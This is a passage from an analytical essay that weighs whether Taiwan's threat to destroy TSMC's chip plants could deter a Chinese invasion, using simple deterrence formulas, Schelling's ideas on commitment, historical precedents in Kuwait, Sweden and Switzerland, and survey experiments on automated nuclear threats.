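McKinney and Harris agree with their critics that N could become too large, which is why they stress reassurance. Harris told ChinaTalk that China will hold back only if the status quo is "barely tolerable", and McKinney thought it was becoming less tolerable. In 1984 Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, said that peaceful unification might take a hundred years or a thousand, but McKinney read a 2021 party resolution as setting a deadline of 2049. They also worry about American gestures of support for Taiwan, such as a president-elect taking a call from Taiwan's president, because they think these suggest to Beijing that Washington is abandoning its "One China" policy.

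In the example, if the status quo became worse for China by 5, N would rise from 2 to 7, and even certain destruction would no longer give China a reason to stay out. Reassurance that lowered N by 1 would reduce the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. Reassuring Beijing may be easier than persuading it that Taiwan would wreck its own largest company.

Chan doubted that there was much to gain. He pointed out that polls in Taiwan have repeatedly found that most people want to keep the island's ambiguous status, so China loses little by waiting, and that Washington already gives the reassurances McKinney and Harris recommend. Cliff agreed that these reassurances were already policy. But if Chan is right about the polls, and Beijing reads them as he does, N is lower than McKinney and Harris fear. A threat against the plants would then be more likely to deter China, but China would also be more likely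 to stay out without one.

### What Chinese commentators and officials have said

The clearest Chinese statement that the plants are worth taking came from the economist Chen Wenling, whom McKinney describes as a former director of the research office of China's State Council, or cabinet. He says she called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC to secure its industry. He also quotes the columnist Chen Feng, who wrote that December that Taiwan's chip industry could be a "springboard" for China's economic transformation. McKinney uses both to show that influential people in China take TSMC into account, though he accepts that the examples don't settle the matter. The title of Chen Feng's article announces the dawn of peaceful unification, which weakens it as evidence about war.

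McKinney reports that the Taiwan Affairs Office, the Chinese government body responsible for Taiwan policy, published a full-page rebuttal of his proposal in December 2021. He says the Chinese government led the way in arguing that its claim to Taiwan is older than semiconductors, so chips don't affect its decisions about invading. The claim is older, but a government that did care about the chip plants would have good reason to make the same argument, because admitting that it feared their loss would show Taiwan which threat to make.

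Some commentators now discuss how China would run TSMC. In August 2026 yam News' *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* ("Who would destroy TSMC in wartime: the United States or the Chinese Communists?") reported on Hupan Kanju, a Beijing social-media account that covers Taiwan. The account recommended giving TSMC and the Taiwanese public three assurances. The company would keep its property rights and control over its operations, it would gain closer access to the mainland market, and smaller firms and ordinary households would share in the growth.

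The account's reasons suggest that C may include more than chips. It called TSMC Taiwan's economic lifeline and argued that the company's fate would affect how well Beijing could govern the island after unification. A working TSMC would provide jobs and tax revenue in a place where many people would resent their new rulers. If Beijing shares this view, destroying the plants would also damage its plans for the occupation. But the account doesn't speak for the government, and it has an obvious interest in calming the Taiwanese readers it addresses.

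These sources mostly concern C, the value of taking the plants, and contain much less about L, the harm China would suffer without them. It is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC suggests that C is large. A large C would by itself make China harder to deter, and it would give Taiwan more reason to want a threat that worked.

### Would the plants stop anyway?

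Sacks, like Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, argued that demolition was unnecessary because foreign suppliers could stop the plants. Washington would only have to ban American firms from supporting them. He cited the historian Chris Miller's account of three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines deposit very thin layers of material or find tiny defects. Without such suppliers, Sacks wrote, Chinese owners could not maintain the captured equipment, let alone keep up with competitors.

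If he is right, China would lose the plants' output whether or not Taiwan destroyed them. The prospect of that loss might still deter an invasion, but Taiwan's threat would add nothing to the deterrent. McKinney objects, as he did to Chen, that Chinese engineers would eventually get captured plants working, so the loss would be temporary.

How much the threat adds depends on how well Beijing expects a ban to work. Suppose Beijing is deterred only if it sees at least a 50% chance of losing the plants. If it sees a 40% chance that a ban would keep them idle for good, the ban alone isn't enough. An independent 20% chance that Taiwan would destroy the plants raises the combined chance of losing them to 52%, which is just enough. But if Beijing already thinks a ban has a 90% chance of working, the ban alone deters it. The same threat then raises the total only to 92%, and frightens Taiwan's citizens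 without being needed to deter Beijing.

Sacks assumes that the suppliers' governments would keep a ban in place, but a remark by another opponent of demolition gives some reason to doubt this. According to McKinney, Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, objected in 2023 that destroying TSMC would bring manufacturing around the world to a standstill. McKinney took this to imply that Washington would go on buying chips from an occupied Taiwan. Flournoy may not have meant that, but an effective supplier ban would stop the same factories and cause the same shortage. Beijing could reasonably wonder whether governments so afraid of losing the chips would maintain a ban for years, which demolition would not require them to do.

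### Supply chains in past crises

Most of this debate relies on reasoning about a war that hasn't happened, but Phuong Pham of the University of Rochester and Melle Scholten of the University of Twente have tried to test part of it against past conflicts. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten 2026) summarises their findings and applies them to Taiwan.

Pham and Scholten start from an old argument that trade prevents war because fighting would interrupt it. They think the amount of trade matters less than what the two sides trade. An invader can seize an oilfield and pump the oil, as Japan did in Borneo, but it cannot do the same with a product whose essential inputs come from several countries it doesn't control. TSMC depends on American design software, Japanese chemicals and Dutch lithography machines, which use German lasers and optics. Pham and Scholten call these dependencies chokepoints,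 meaning places in the supply chain where one firm or country controls an input that is hard to replace. They conclude that if TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have more reason to invade, because it could capture the whole process.

The underlying study is *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), published in the *Review of International Political Economy*. A global value chain is production carried out in stages across several countries. A 2023 conference version with the same title introduced the measure on which the argument depends, the extent to which traded goods contain foreign inputs.

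Pham and Scholten used qualitative comparative analysis to study which international crises escalated. This method looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome. They also did a case study of the chip industry and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. They found that global value chains are "on the whole" pacifying, and that bringing production home can unintentionally make peace less secure.

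This is useful evidence that shared production and restraint tend to go together. It does not give a value for L, because the method finds patterns but does not estimate how much a supply chain changes the chance of war. Comparing crises also leaves out disputes that never became crises, where deterrence may have worked best. Countries with complicated supply chains may also differ from others in wealth, alliances or government, any of which could help keep the peace. No past crisis closely resembles one over Taiwan, where a nuclear power claims the territory where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

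The study also does not test deliberate destruction. Pham and Scholten argue that conquest is unrewarding because the invader cannot capture the foreign suppliers, which would be true even if every machine in Taiwan survived. Their argument therefore supports Sacks more than McKinney. They do mention the reported ability of ASML and TSMC to disable machines remotely, and take this to mean that an invader would win factories that produce nothing, but they present it as one illustration of a wider dependence. A finding that working supply chains discourage war is not evidence that a threat to wreck them would also discourage it.

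### How export controls reduce the threat

The United States and its partners have restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. McKinney thinks these controls weaken deterrence, because China has no reason to fear losing goods it no longer receives. He writes that "the more export controls in peace, the less the technological shock" when war cuts off the remaining supply.

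The controls can reduce L in two ways. They have already imposed part of the loss, so destroying the plants would add less. They also push China to develop substitutes, and its progress in making its own chips would lower L further. If the two effects together reduced L from 7 to 4, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.71. If L fell to 2, which equals N in the example, no threat would work.

McKinney thinks it would also be dangerous for China's substitutes to fail, because Beijing might then conclude that it could get ahead in computing only by taking Taiwan's industry. In the example, C might rise from 3 to 8. The controls would still have imposed their part of the loss, so L might remain at 4, and the threshold would be 10/12, or 0.83. Taiwan would need an even more credible threat than if the substitutes had succeeded. McKinney concludes that export controls make a threat against the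 plants more necessary, but the same reasoning implies that they also make it less likely to work.

What the controls cover may matter a great deal. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger (2023), a former US deputy national security adviser, asked whether the United States and its partners should restrict chipmaking tools, including older types, to increase China's dependence on imported chips. He called this the "jet-engine strategy" because it would withhold the tools and subsystems needed to make a product but not the product itself, and he warned of significant costs. If it worked, L would stay high, since China would keep buying chips that it couldn't make. A ban on the chips themselves would lower L.

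Pham and Scholten share McKinney's concern and prefer narrow controls with clear conditions for lifting them. They admit that this preference rests on a judgement about when war is most likely. Controls may be worth having if the danger is greatest in the next few years, because China cannot replace everything quickly. They cite assessments that it will not have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030. If the danger is spread over a longer period, they think it better to preserve China's dependence.

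American policy has recently become less strict. According to Pham and Scholten, Washington lifted its restrictions on chip-design software in July 2025, began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 AI processors case by case in January 2026, and later cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies. TSMC makes these processors in Taiwan. If the sales go ahead and Chinese firms come to rely on the processors, China will have more to lose if TSMC's plants are destroyed. It will also have more computing power in the meantime, which the controls were meant to prevent.

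### Could China gain from the plants' destruction?

L might even be negative, meaning the attacker would gain from the destruction. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC* described Claus Aasholm's reasoning about a possible Chinese plan to eliminate Taiwan's chip industry instead of capturing it. Taiwan had 22% of the world's chipmaking capacity, South Korea 28% and China 12%. If a war eliminated Taiwan's and South Korea's capacity, China would become the largest producer. Electronics might be set back 15 or 20 years, but the world would still need to buy them.

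The figures don't quite support the argument. Aasholm puts China's share after such a war at about a third, but 12 of the remaining 50 percentage points is 24%. If Taiwan destroyed its own plants, China's share would rise only from 12% to about 15%, so most of the supposed gain depends on a much larger war that also destroys South Korea's industry. A bigger share of a smaller market could also leave China worse off, especially if the lost chips were advanced ones it couldn't make. Aasholm offered the idea as a scenario and gave no evidence that Beijing thinks this way.

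In a more plausible version, China does lose from the destruction but also cares how much the United States loses. Suppose wrecking the plants would cost China 7 and the United States 10, and Beijing counts half of any American loss as a gain. The L that matters to its decision is then 7 − 5, or 2. With N also at 2, the threat could not deter China. An attacker preoccupied with its relative position might accept the destruction of an industry that its rival depends on even more heavily than it does.

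### Kuwait's oilfields, 1990–91

Iraq made a threat of this general kind after invading Kuwait in August 1990. In September its government threatened to destroy oilfields in the region if the international embargo strangled Iraq, and its troops placed explosives at Kuwaiti wells. Iraq counts here as the defender and the American-led coalition as the attacker, although Iraq started the conflict.

The coalition took seriously the danger that Iraq would destroy Kuwait's oil fields. In a letter dated 5 January 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, not to do this. The coalition nevertheless started bombing on 17 January and launched its ground offensive on 24 February. Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells, many of them shortly before the ground offensive. Firefighters put out the last fire in November.

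Iraq's threat to burn Kuwait's oil wells failed to deter the coalition, even though Iraq had much less reason to back down than Taiwan would have. The wells belonged to Kuwait, and Iraq gave up little by burning them once it expected to lose the territory. If anything, the threat was easier to believe because Iraq had seized the wells. For the same reason, the case is not evidence that a state would destroy an industry its own people depend on.

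Iraq's threat to burn Kuwait's oil is better evidence about the attacker's side. The coalition wanted to reverse the annexation of Kuwait and protect Saudi Arabia, so its N was large. Its L was fairly small, partly because the embargo had already taken Kuwaiti oil off the market. Saudi Arabia and other producers had made up most of the shortfall, and importing countries had had months to adjust. McKinney's argument about export controls applies here too, because the embargo had imposed much of the loss in advance.

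Kuwait had the most to lose from the fires, but its exiled government still wanted the coalition to attack because it valued recovering the country more than saving the wells. Beijing also describes taking Taiwan as recovering its own territory. If its leaders value recovering the island more than saving its chip industry, Sacks is right and the threat would fail. But Kuwait could expect to pump oil again once the fires were out, and it resumed exports in the summer of 1991, whereas a wrecked chip industry would be much harder to restore.

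## Binding the defender in advance

A defender that would rather not carry out its threat can try, before any attack, to make backing down impossible or damaging to itself. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) why this can work. McKinney and Harris's two suggestions for Taiwan, a public pledge and an automatic mechanism, follow his logic.

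### Giving up the freedom to back down

Schelling argued that an extra option can hurt a bargainer, though it does no harm to someone acting alone, who can ignore it. In bargaining, each side acts on what it expects the other to do, so a bargainer who is able to give in will face pressure to do so. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees the bridge burn knows that a show of force won't make the army leave.

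In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees the wheel go in time and believes there is no spare. If both drivers throw out their wheels, they crash.

A commitment device is a step taken in advance that prevents or penalizes backing down. If Taiwan could guarantee that its chip plants would be destroyed in an invasion, China would have to choose between invading without gaining working plants and staying out.

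A defender that binds itself must destroy its plants even when it would be better off keeping them. In the earlier example, a defender with an even chance of holding out did better by 37.5 if it kept the plants, so a binding promise would leave it that much worse off if an attack came anyway. Suppose the promise lowers the chance of an attack from 10% to 8%. The defender then loses an average of 2.2 more on the plants, but it also avoids a war in two cases out of every hundred. The promise is worth making if a war does more than 110 of other damage, which is slightly more than the plants are worth. False alarms would raise that threshold, because they could destroy the plants without a war.

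Peter Harris used similar reasoning in 19FortyFive's *How Taiwan Can Help to Deter a Chinese Invasion* against critics who would rely on foreign suppliers to keep captured plants from running. He doubted that the United States and its allies could commit to cutting off supplies to the plants, since the world was still buying Russian oil and gas 15 months into the war in Ukraine. But Taiwan's promise to destroy the plants has the same weakness unless something holds Taiwan to it.

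### A penalty for failing to act

Most binding devices leave the defender free to keep its plants but impose a penalty, K, if it does. As before, c is the chance of defeat, V is the plants' value to the defender's side without an occupation, v is their value to that side under one, D is the value of denial, and R is the harm from reprisals.

Keeping the plants is now worth (1 − c)V + cv − K, while destroying them is still worth c(D − R). Destroying them is the better choice when

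c > (V − K) / (V + D − R − v).

With the earlier example values, a penalty K of 25 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 75/125, or 0.6. When D was only 30, even a defender certain of defeat preferred to keep the plants, but with the same penalty it would destroy them once the chance of defeat passed 0.79. With D back at 60, K would have to exceed 37.5 to make destruction the better choice at even odds. It would have to be at least 100, the full value of the plants, to make destruction the better choice whatever the odds.

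This treats K as a penalty that the defender pays whether or not it survives. Voters can remove a president who breaks a promise, and other states can stop believing a government that does, but only if there is still an election to hold or a government to deal with. If the defender pays K only when it holds out, keeping the plants is worth (1 − c)(V − K) + cv, and the condition becomes

c > (V − K) / (V − K + D − R − v).

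A K of 25 now lowers the threshold only from 0.8 to 0.75. When D is 30, the penalty no longer makes the threat credible, because a defender certain to lose expects to escape it. Making destruction the better choice at even odds would take a K of more than 75, twice as much as before. Penalties that depend on the state's survival are therefore weakest when conquest is most likely, which is also when the defender has least to lose by destroying the plants.

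A penalty would work better if it still applied after the state was conquered. Allies might make their support for a government in exile depend on whether it had kept its promise. An added penalty of just 5 after conquest would lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.71. But the allies would then have to punish a friendly government for sparing its citizens' jobs, and Beijing could doubt that they would.

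### Pledges, laws and preparations

In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a state to show that it means what it says. It can tie its hands by setting up a penalty that it will suffer only if it fails to follow through, or it can sink costs by spending resources at the outset that it cannot recover, whatever it does later.

K is a cost of the first kind. A sunk cost does not appear in the formula, because the defender has incurred it whether it keeps the plants or destroys them. It can still influence the attacker if only a serious government would have incurred it. This is a weak test for a self-destruction threat, because preventing a war is worth so much to Taiwan that a government planning to back down might also spend heavily to look serious.

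#### A public pledge

McKinney and Harris support their suggestion of a public pledge by citing a 1994 article by Fearon on how domestic audiences punish leaders who back down. A president who made such a pledge would give up some freedom of action and risk their reputation. Beijing could see the pledge, but not how much Taiwanese voters would mind if the president broke it.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes survey experiments in which Americans punished leaders for backing down from explicit nuclear threats but not from ambiguous ones. McKinney and Harris suggest a promise never to let the chip industry fall into an adversary's hands, but this may be too vague for the public to punish a president much for breaking it. A president who backed down could say that Taiwan had not yet lost the plants, or that foreign suppliers had already made them useless.

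Taiwanese voters might also be relieved if their government broke its promise to destroy the plants. Someone who works at TSMC, or whose pension depends on it, has little reason to punish a president for leaving them intact. If enough voters felt this way, K would be negative, and the government would lose political support by keeping its promise.

#### A law

A law could remove the government's discretion by requiring officials to destroy the plants in stated circumstances. Beijing could read the text and follow the debate. If the bill passed easily, Beijing would learn that support for the threat went beyond one president. It would learn the opposite if the bill failed, or passed narrowly after an angry campaign.

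The legislature could repeal the law, and a government at war might suspend it by emergency decree or ignore it. Officials could be punished for disobedience only if the courts were still sitting afterwards, so the penalty has the same weakness as punishment by voters. A law might do more by making the order easier to carry out. It could protect staff from prosecution for obeying and settle in advance how the state would compensate TSMC's shareholders. But a reluctant president could decline to give the order.

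#### Visible preparations

A government could train teams to wreck its plants, hold exercises and plan the evacuation of engineers. These preparations would cost money and probably drive away some business, since customers and investors might not want to depend on plants that the government was preparing to wreck. Beijing could see the exercises, but it could not tell from them whether the government would order the destruction, and the government could quickly stand the teams down.

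The preparations are mostly sunk costs, but they also make the plan more likely to succeed. In the earlier example, Beijing put the chance of losing the plants at 42%, partly because it saw a 60% chance that Taiwan's people would carry out the order in time. If exercises raised that 60% to 90%, Beijing's overall estimate would rise to 63%, even if it thought Taiwan's president was no more determined than before. That would be enough to deter Beijing if its threshold was 50%.

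Evacuating the engineers would make the plants worth less to Taiwan, so the government would lose less by destroying them. If V fell to 80 and v to 5, the threshold would drop from 0.8 to 0.67. But the plants would also be worth less to China, and if D fell from 60 to 45 as a result, the threshold would rise again to 0.76.

### Letting someone else decide

Schelling also pointed out that a bargainer can gain by handing the decision to an agent who has different interests or no authority to change the instructions. A landlord who finds it hard to refuse a tenant can leave rent collection to a manager whose pay depends on it.

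For a chip plant, the agent might be a military commander with standing authority to give the order. The president would give up control over the timing and any bargain that needed the plants intact. A commander who gave the plants' economic value half as much weight as the president did would destroy them once the chance of defeat passed 0.59, below the president's threshold of 0.8. Delegation would also make it harder for China to prevent the order by killing the president or cutting communications with Taipei.

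Nuclear strategy has precedents. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. An attacker can learn that a delegation exists, but it can't easily learn the private instructions or what the officer holding the authority would do under pressure. The president can also withdraw the authority by phone if the lines still work, and the officer or the plant's staff might refuse to act.

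The agent could be foreign. McKinney thinks involving ASML and the Dutch government in shutting down the lithography machines makes the threat more credible. Dutch officials would not depend on the plants for work or fear an occupier's reprisals. But they too would have reasons to hesitate, since they would be responsible for a worldwide chip shortage and might want to keep trading with China.

### The doomsday machine

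In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme case of automatic commitment. He imagined a doomsday machine, a computer connected to sensors that would destroy all human life if it detected a set number of nuclear explosions on American soil. An enemy who understood it would have every reason not to attack. Kahn thought the machine was unacceptable, chiefly because nobody could control it, and he used it to show that a deterrent should not be judged only by how frightening and certain it is.

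A doomsday machine can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it before deciding to attack and its owner would find it very hard to switch off. The first condition is not met in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, whose plot depends on the Soviet Union having built such a machine but not yet announced it.

The real Soviet Union built a partial version, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one and contact with the leadership was lost, the system passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. The system could assure Soviet leaders that someone would retaliate if they died, but it could add little to Washington's existing fears because Moscow kept it secret during the Cold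 War.

An automatic mechanism for chip plants would do less damage, but it would have to meet the same requirements. Taipei would be unable to save the plants even if the landing failed or China offered good terms. Even if Taipei announced the mechanism and let foreign inspectors examine it, Beijing would still wonder whether it was armed and whether it had a hidden off switch, since any sensible government would want one and deny having it. With such a switch, the president would still have a choice, and K would be only the trouble of using the switch.

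The mechanism must also survive an attack, and this third requirement conflicts with the other two. The more Taipei shows Beijing to convince it, the more Beijing learns about what to bomb, hack or seize first. If Taipei reveals nothing, the mechanism may be safe, but it will not deter. Taiwan could prove that a mechanism exists while hiding where parts of it are, or build several and reveal only some. Either would protect the mechanism better, but Beijing would have to take the hidden parts on trust.

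McKinney warns that China could block a remote disablement mechanism by cutting its communications. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and Chinese ships have already cut the two that serve the outlying Matsu islands, in what China treated as accidents. If China cut the rest before an invasion, a shutdown signal from abroad might never arrive. McKinney recommends satellite links that are harder to jam. Taiwan could instead design the mechanism to act when it lost contact, but then a ship's anchor or an earthquake that cut the cables might also set it off.

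### Do people believe machines more?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. In three survey experiments, participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Everyone first read a version in which he did not mention nuclear weapons, then two versions in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. In one, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, he announced that an AI system would automatically launch a nuclear weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

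The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public, about half of whom read each nuclear version. People who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing his red line (20% compared with 11%).

This version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more believable but no longer had a statistically significant effect on people's willingness to defy the threat.

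In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 British members of parliament read all three versions. On average they put the chance of a nuclear strike at 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% when Putin would decide and 39% when the machine would. The last two figures did not differ significantly in statistical terms, but the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the response was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for a machine that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

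Of these participants, the MPs most resemble the leaders Taiwan would need to convince, and automation barely changed their beliefs. Making the threat explicit changed them more, by about four points. If Chinese leaders reacted the same way, Taiwan would gain more credibility by stating the threat plainly than by automating it, though neither gain would be large.

The experiments are relevant to chip plants because carrying out the nuclear threat would also badly hurt the state that made it. NATO could retaliate, so Putin would have good reason not to follow through. But the scenario left out the hardest part of Taiwan's problem. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the order was in place and, in the automated version, that the system was on. Beijing would have to find this out for itself. It could also try to disable the mechanism, which the scenario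 did not allow.

Accidents would also affect the two threats differently. In the first experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental nuclear strike by about 13 points, but had no significant effect on the MPs' estimate. An accidental launch could kill people in Britain, so fear of one might make the British more willing to back down. If a mechanism wrecked Taiwan's plants by accident in peacetime, Taiwan would suffer most and would have no plants left to threaten to destroy.

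### Sweden's iron mines

McKinney and Harris support their Swedish precedent with a 1960 article by Gunnar Hägglöf, a Swedish diplomat who negotiated his country's wartime trade with Germany. They describe the threat to wreck the iron mines as part of a wider strategy of deterrence. Hägglöf was well placed to know what Sweden had prepared, but he was not an impartial judge of what the policy achieved because he had helped to conduct it.

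Germany had good reason to want the mines intact, because Swedish ore was rich in iron and let German steelmakers use less coke, labour and furnace capacity.

*Swedes Prepare*, a wire report from February 1942, cited Scandinavian sources in London as saying that the plans to destroy the mines were ready. Sweden was also calling up reserves and fortifying part of its border with occupied Norway. It prepared openly because it knew it could not defeat a large German attack and wanted to show in advance what an invasion would involve. Newspapers on the other side of the world were describing the preparations, so Berlin could hardly have missed them, but the report is not evidence that German leaders believed Sweden would destroy the mines.

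*Hitler's Planned Invasion of Sweden*, a press report from Berlin in July 1945, gives a doubtful account of why Germany never attacked. It describes captured documents in which Hitler ordered an invasion in February 1942, with 45 divisions under Fedor von Bock. He supposedly never gave the final order because he learned that the Swedish cabinet had ordered mobilisation. But von Bock was commanding an army group in Ukraine at the time, and Germany could hardly have spared 45 divisions from the war against the Soviet Union. Even if the account were true, it would credit the mobilisation, not the threat to the mines, with preventing the invasion.

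Sweden was also selling Germany the ore, and an invasion would have put that supply at risk. Fighting alone might have stopped the mines for months. The plan to destroy them increased the risk, but we can't tell how much it contributed to Germany's decision not to invade. Sweden is a good example of a state openly preparing a threat to destroy its own industry, but it is weak evidence that such a threat works.

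### Switzerland's tunnels

After France fell in June 1940, Germany and Italy surrounded almost all of Switzerland. Their trade with each other depended heavily on Swiss railways, especially the lines through the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels under the Alps. *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940* (Farquet 2022) reports that more than three times as much coal crossed Switzerland to Italy in 1941 as in 1939. Swissinfo, citing an official Swiss commission of historians, reported that more than 40% of Italy's coal came this way over the whole war.

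General Henri Guisan, the Swiss commander, decided to move most of his remaining troops into the redoubt, a mountain stronghold around the tunnels. Swiss forces would blow up the tunnels if Germany attacked, and they had also prepared the country's factories for destruction. The Sunday Times' *The Swiss "War"*, published after the fighting ended in 1945, described the plan as a deterrent because an invader would be certain to lose the main prize. The army blasted caverns in the rock for food and munitions, and built roads and cable railways to supply its positions. The plan meant giving up the five largest towns to an invader, and the authorities told civilians they would have to stay where they were.

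In Fearon's terms, the caverns and roads were sunk costs. Stationing the army around the tunnels also made the demolition more likely to succeed, because a German force would have to fight through the mountains to prevent it.

German officials knew of the danger before Switzerland was fully ready. In August 1940 the French ambassador in Bern, Robert Coulondre, reported that the Swiss were determined to blow up both tunnels and that Germany could not ignore this. A few weeks later Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official in the German foreign ministry, wrote to his minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, that Switzerland could not seriously resist an attack but would "probably" destroy the tunnels. Farquet notes that the Swiss did not complete their demolition scheme until 1942. Weizsäcker had been Germany's envoy in Bern for four years, so he may have relied more on his knowledge of the Swiss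 than on any information about their preparations.

The letter is rare direct evidence that an official on the attacking side believed a threat of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the threat changed the decision. Weizsäcker called Switzerland first of all a problem between Germany and Italy, because the Italians wanted a border far to the north, and mentioned the tunnels as a further reason for caution.

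Farquet gives a similar ranking of the reasons Germany did not invade. He puts German military priorities first, because Switzerland was no use for attacking France, and after France fell Hitler turned to Britain and then to the Soviet Union. Italy's reluctance, which came partly from wanting a buffer between itself and Germany, is second. The value of the railway route is third, but Farquet considers it Switzerland's one real asset and much more important than its army. The German army drafted invasion plans between June and October 1940, and in six of the eight drafts it estimated that between 9 and 11.5 divisions would be enough. It stopped work on the plans in November, more than a year before the Swiss finished preparing the tunnels.

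Farquet also doubts the Swiss tradition that the redoubt was a show of defiance. On 6 July 1940, Switzerland cut its forces from about 450,000 men to 150,000, as Germany had wanted. He sees the redoubt partly as a way to appease Germany while appearing to prepare for resistance, although it also served as a warning that the tunnels were at risk. The German historian Schäfer, whose work Swissinfo reported, gives more weight to the military danger, arguing that Germany would have attacked through Switzerland to reach southern France if the French had not accepted a ceasefire. He and Farquet disagree about how close Germany came to invading, but neither considers the threat to the tunnels the main reason it didn't.

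The Swiss threat was also easier to believe than Taiwan's would be. Losing the tunnels would have hurt Switzerland without destroying its largest industry, and under occupation Germany and Italy would have gained most of the benefit of keeping them open. In the formula, V and v were small compared with D, so Switzerland needed little or no penalty to make destruction the better choice.

Switzerland also kept the trains running. During trade talks in late June 1940, the chief German negotiator, Hans Richard Hemmen, warned that closing the rail route would be a cause for war. The threat to destroy the tunnels could therefore discourage an invasion only as long as Switzerland left them open in peacetime.

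## Threats that make destruction likely but not certain

A defender that would never choose to destroy its own industry can still make an attacker fear its loss by letting events put it at risk. In *Randomization of Promises and Threats* and the next chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explained that a threat that leaves something to chance exposes both sides to a disaster that neither wants and neither fully controls. His example is two people in a small boat. If one says he will capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows, nobody believes him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it may tip over whether he means it to or not, so the other has a reason to row.

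An invasion or blockade of Taiwan might ruin its chip plants even if nobody in Taipei ordered their destruction. Beijing would therefore have to take the possible loss of the plants into account even if it didn't believe a Taiwanese pledge to destroy them.

### Bluffs, lotteries and loss of control

Unlike a bluff, which the defender won't carry out if the attacker ignores it, a threat left to chance creates a real risk that the industry will be destroyed, even though the defender hopes it won't be.

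A threat of this kind also differs from a lottery that the defender runs itself. Schelling saw the appeal of such a lottery. A threat that works is never carried out, so even a huge one does the defender no damage. But if the attacker misunderstands the threat, or cares less about the loss than the defender supposed, the defender has to carry it out. Threatening only a chance of destruction reduces the average damage in those cases. In the earlier example, China stayed out if it saw more than a 50% chance of losing the plants. A promise to toss a coin weighted slightly towards destruction would therefore deter China as well as a promise of certain destruction, and would roughly halve Taiwan's average loss if China invaded anyway.

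A president who let a coin toss decide whether to destroy the industry would still have to give the order after losing, and would have the same reasons not to. The lottery would need a commitment device, such as an automatic mechanism with the odds built in, so that no official has to give the order. Schelling described the position of someone who leaves the outcome to chance as "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

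In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) apply the idea to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy would not have chosen nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, but he could order a naval blockade and accept that he did not fully control what followed. On 27 October a local Soviet commander, reading his orders more broadly than Moscow intended, shot down an American spy plane. The same day the crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo. The next morning the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles, in a settlement that included an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove missiles from Turkey.

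### How Taiwan could lose the plants without an order

The most obvious danger is fighting nearby, since missiles sometimes miss their targets and troops may end up fighting close to a plant. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, told the American broadcaster CBS that a war would destroy the company along with everything else, according to yam News.

An undamaged plant could also stop for lack of power or materials. Mark Liu gave this as his main reason for warning that an invasion would stop TSMC's factories. According to Domino Theory, he said the plants depend on a "real-time connection with the outside world", meaning Europe, Japan and the United States, for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and help with diagnosing faults. Taiwan's economics ministry later made a similar argument. According to yam News, it said that a cut in foreign supplies and an unstable electricity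 supply would soon paralyse the plants, even if no bomb hit them.

Even without the evacuation that McKinney and Harris proposed, engineers who feared the fighting or the occupation might flee or stop going to work.

Finally, a local commander cut off from Taipei might wreck a plant without orders, and so might an employee who could not bear to work for the occupier. Leaders can have only loose control over their own side. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to Dixit and colleagues, the US Navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, even though the defence secretary had explicitly told it to use gentler ones. Taipei would probably have less control over events during an invasion than Washington had over its fleet in 1962.

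Liu knew the plants as well as anyone, but he also had a motive to make war sound futile. Focus Taiwan reported that the interview aired as Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, began a trip to Asia that might include Taiwan, and China was warning of "forceful measures" if she visited. He warned about the factories stopping, not about whether they could restart. If a war had a 60% chance of stopping the plants, and half of the stopped plants would restart within a few years, the chance of a lasting loss for any one plant would be 30%. Chang did speak of destruction, but as a general remark about war, not an engineer's estimate.

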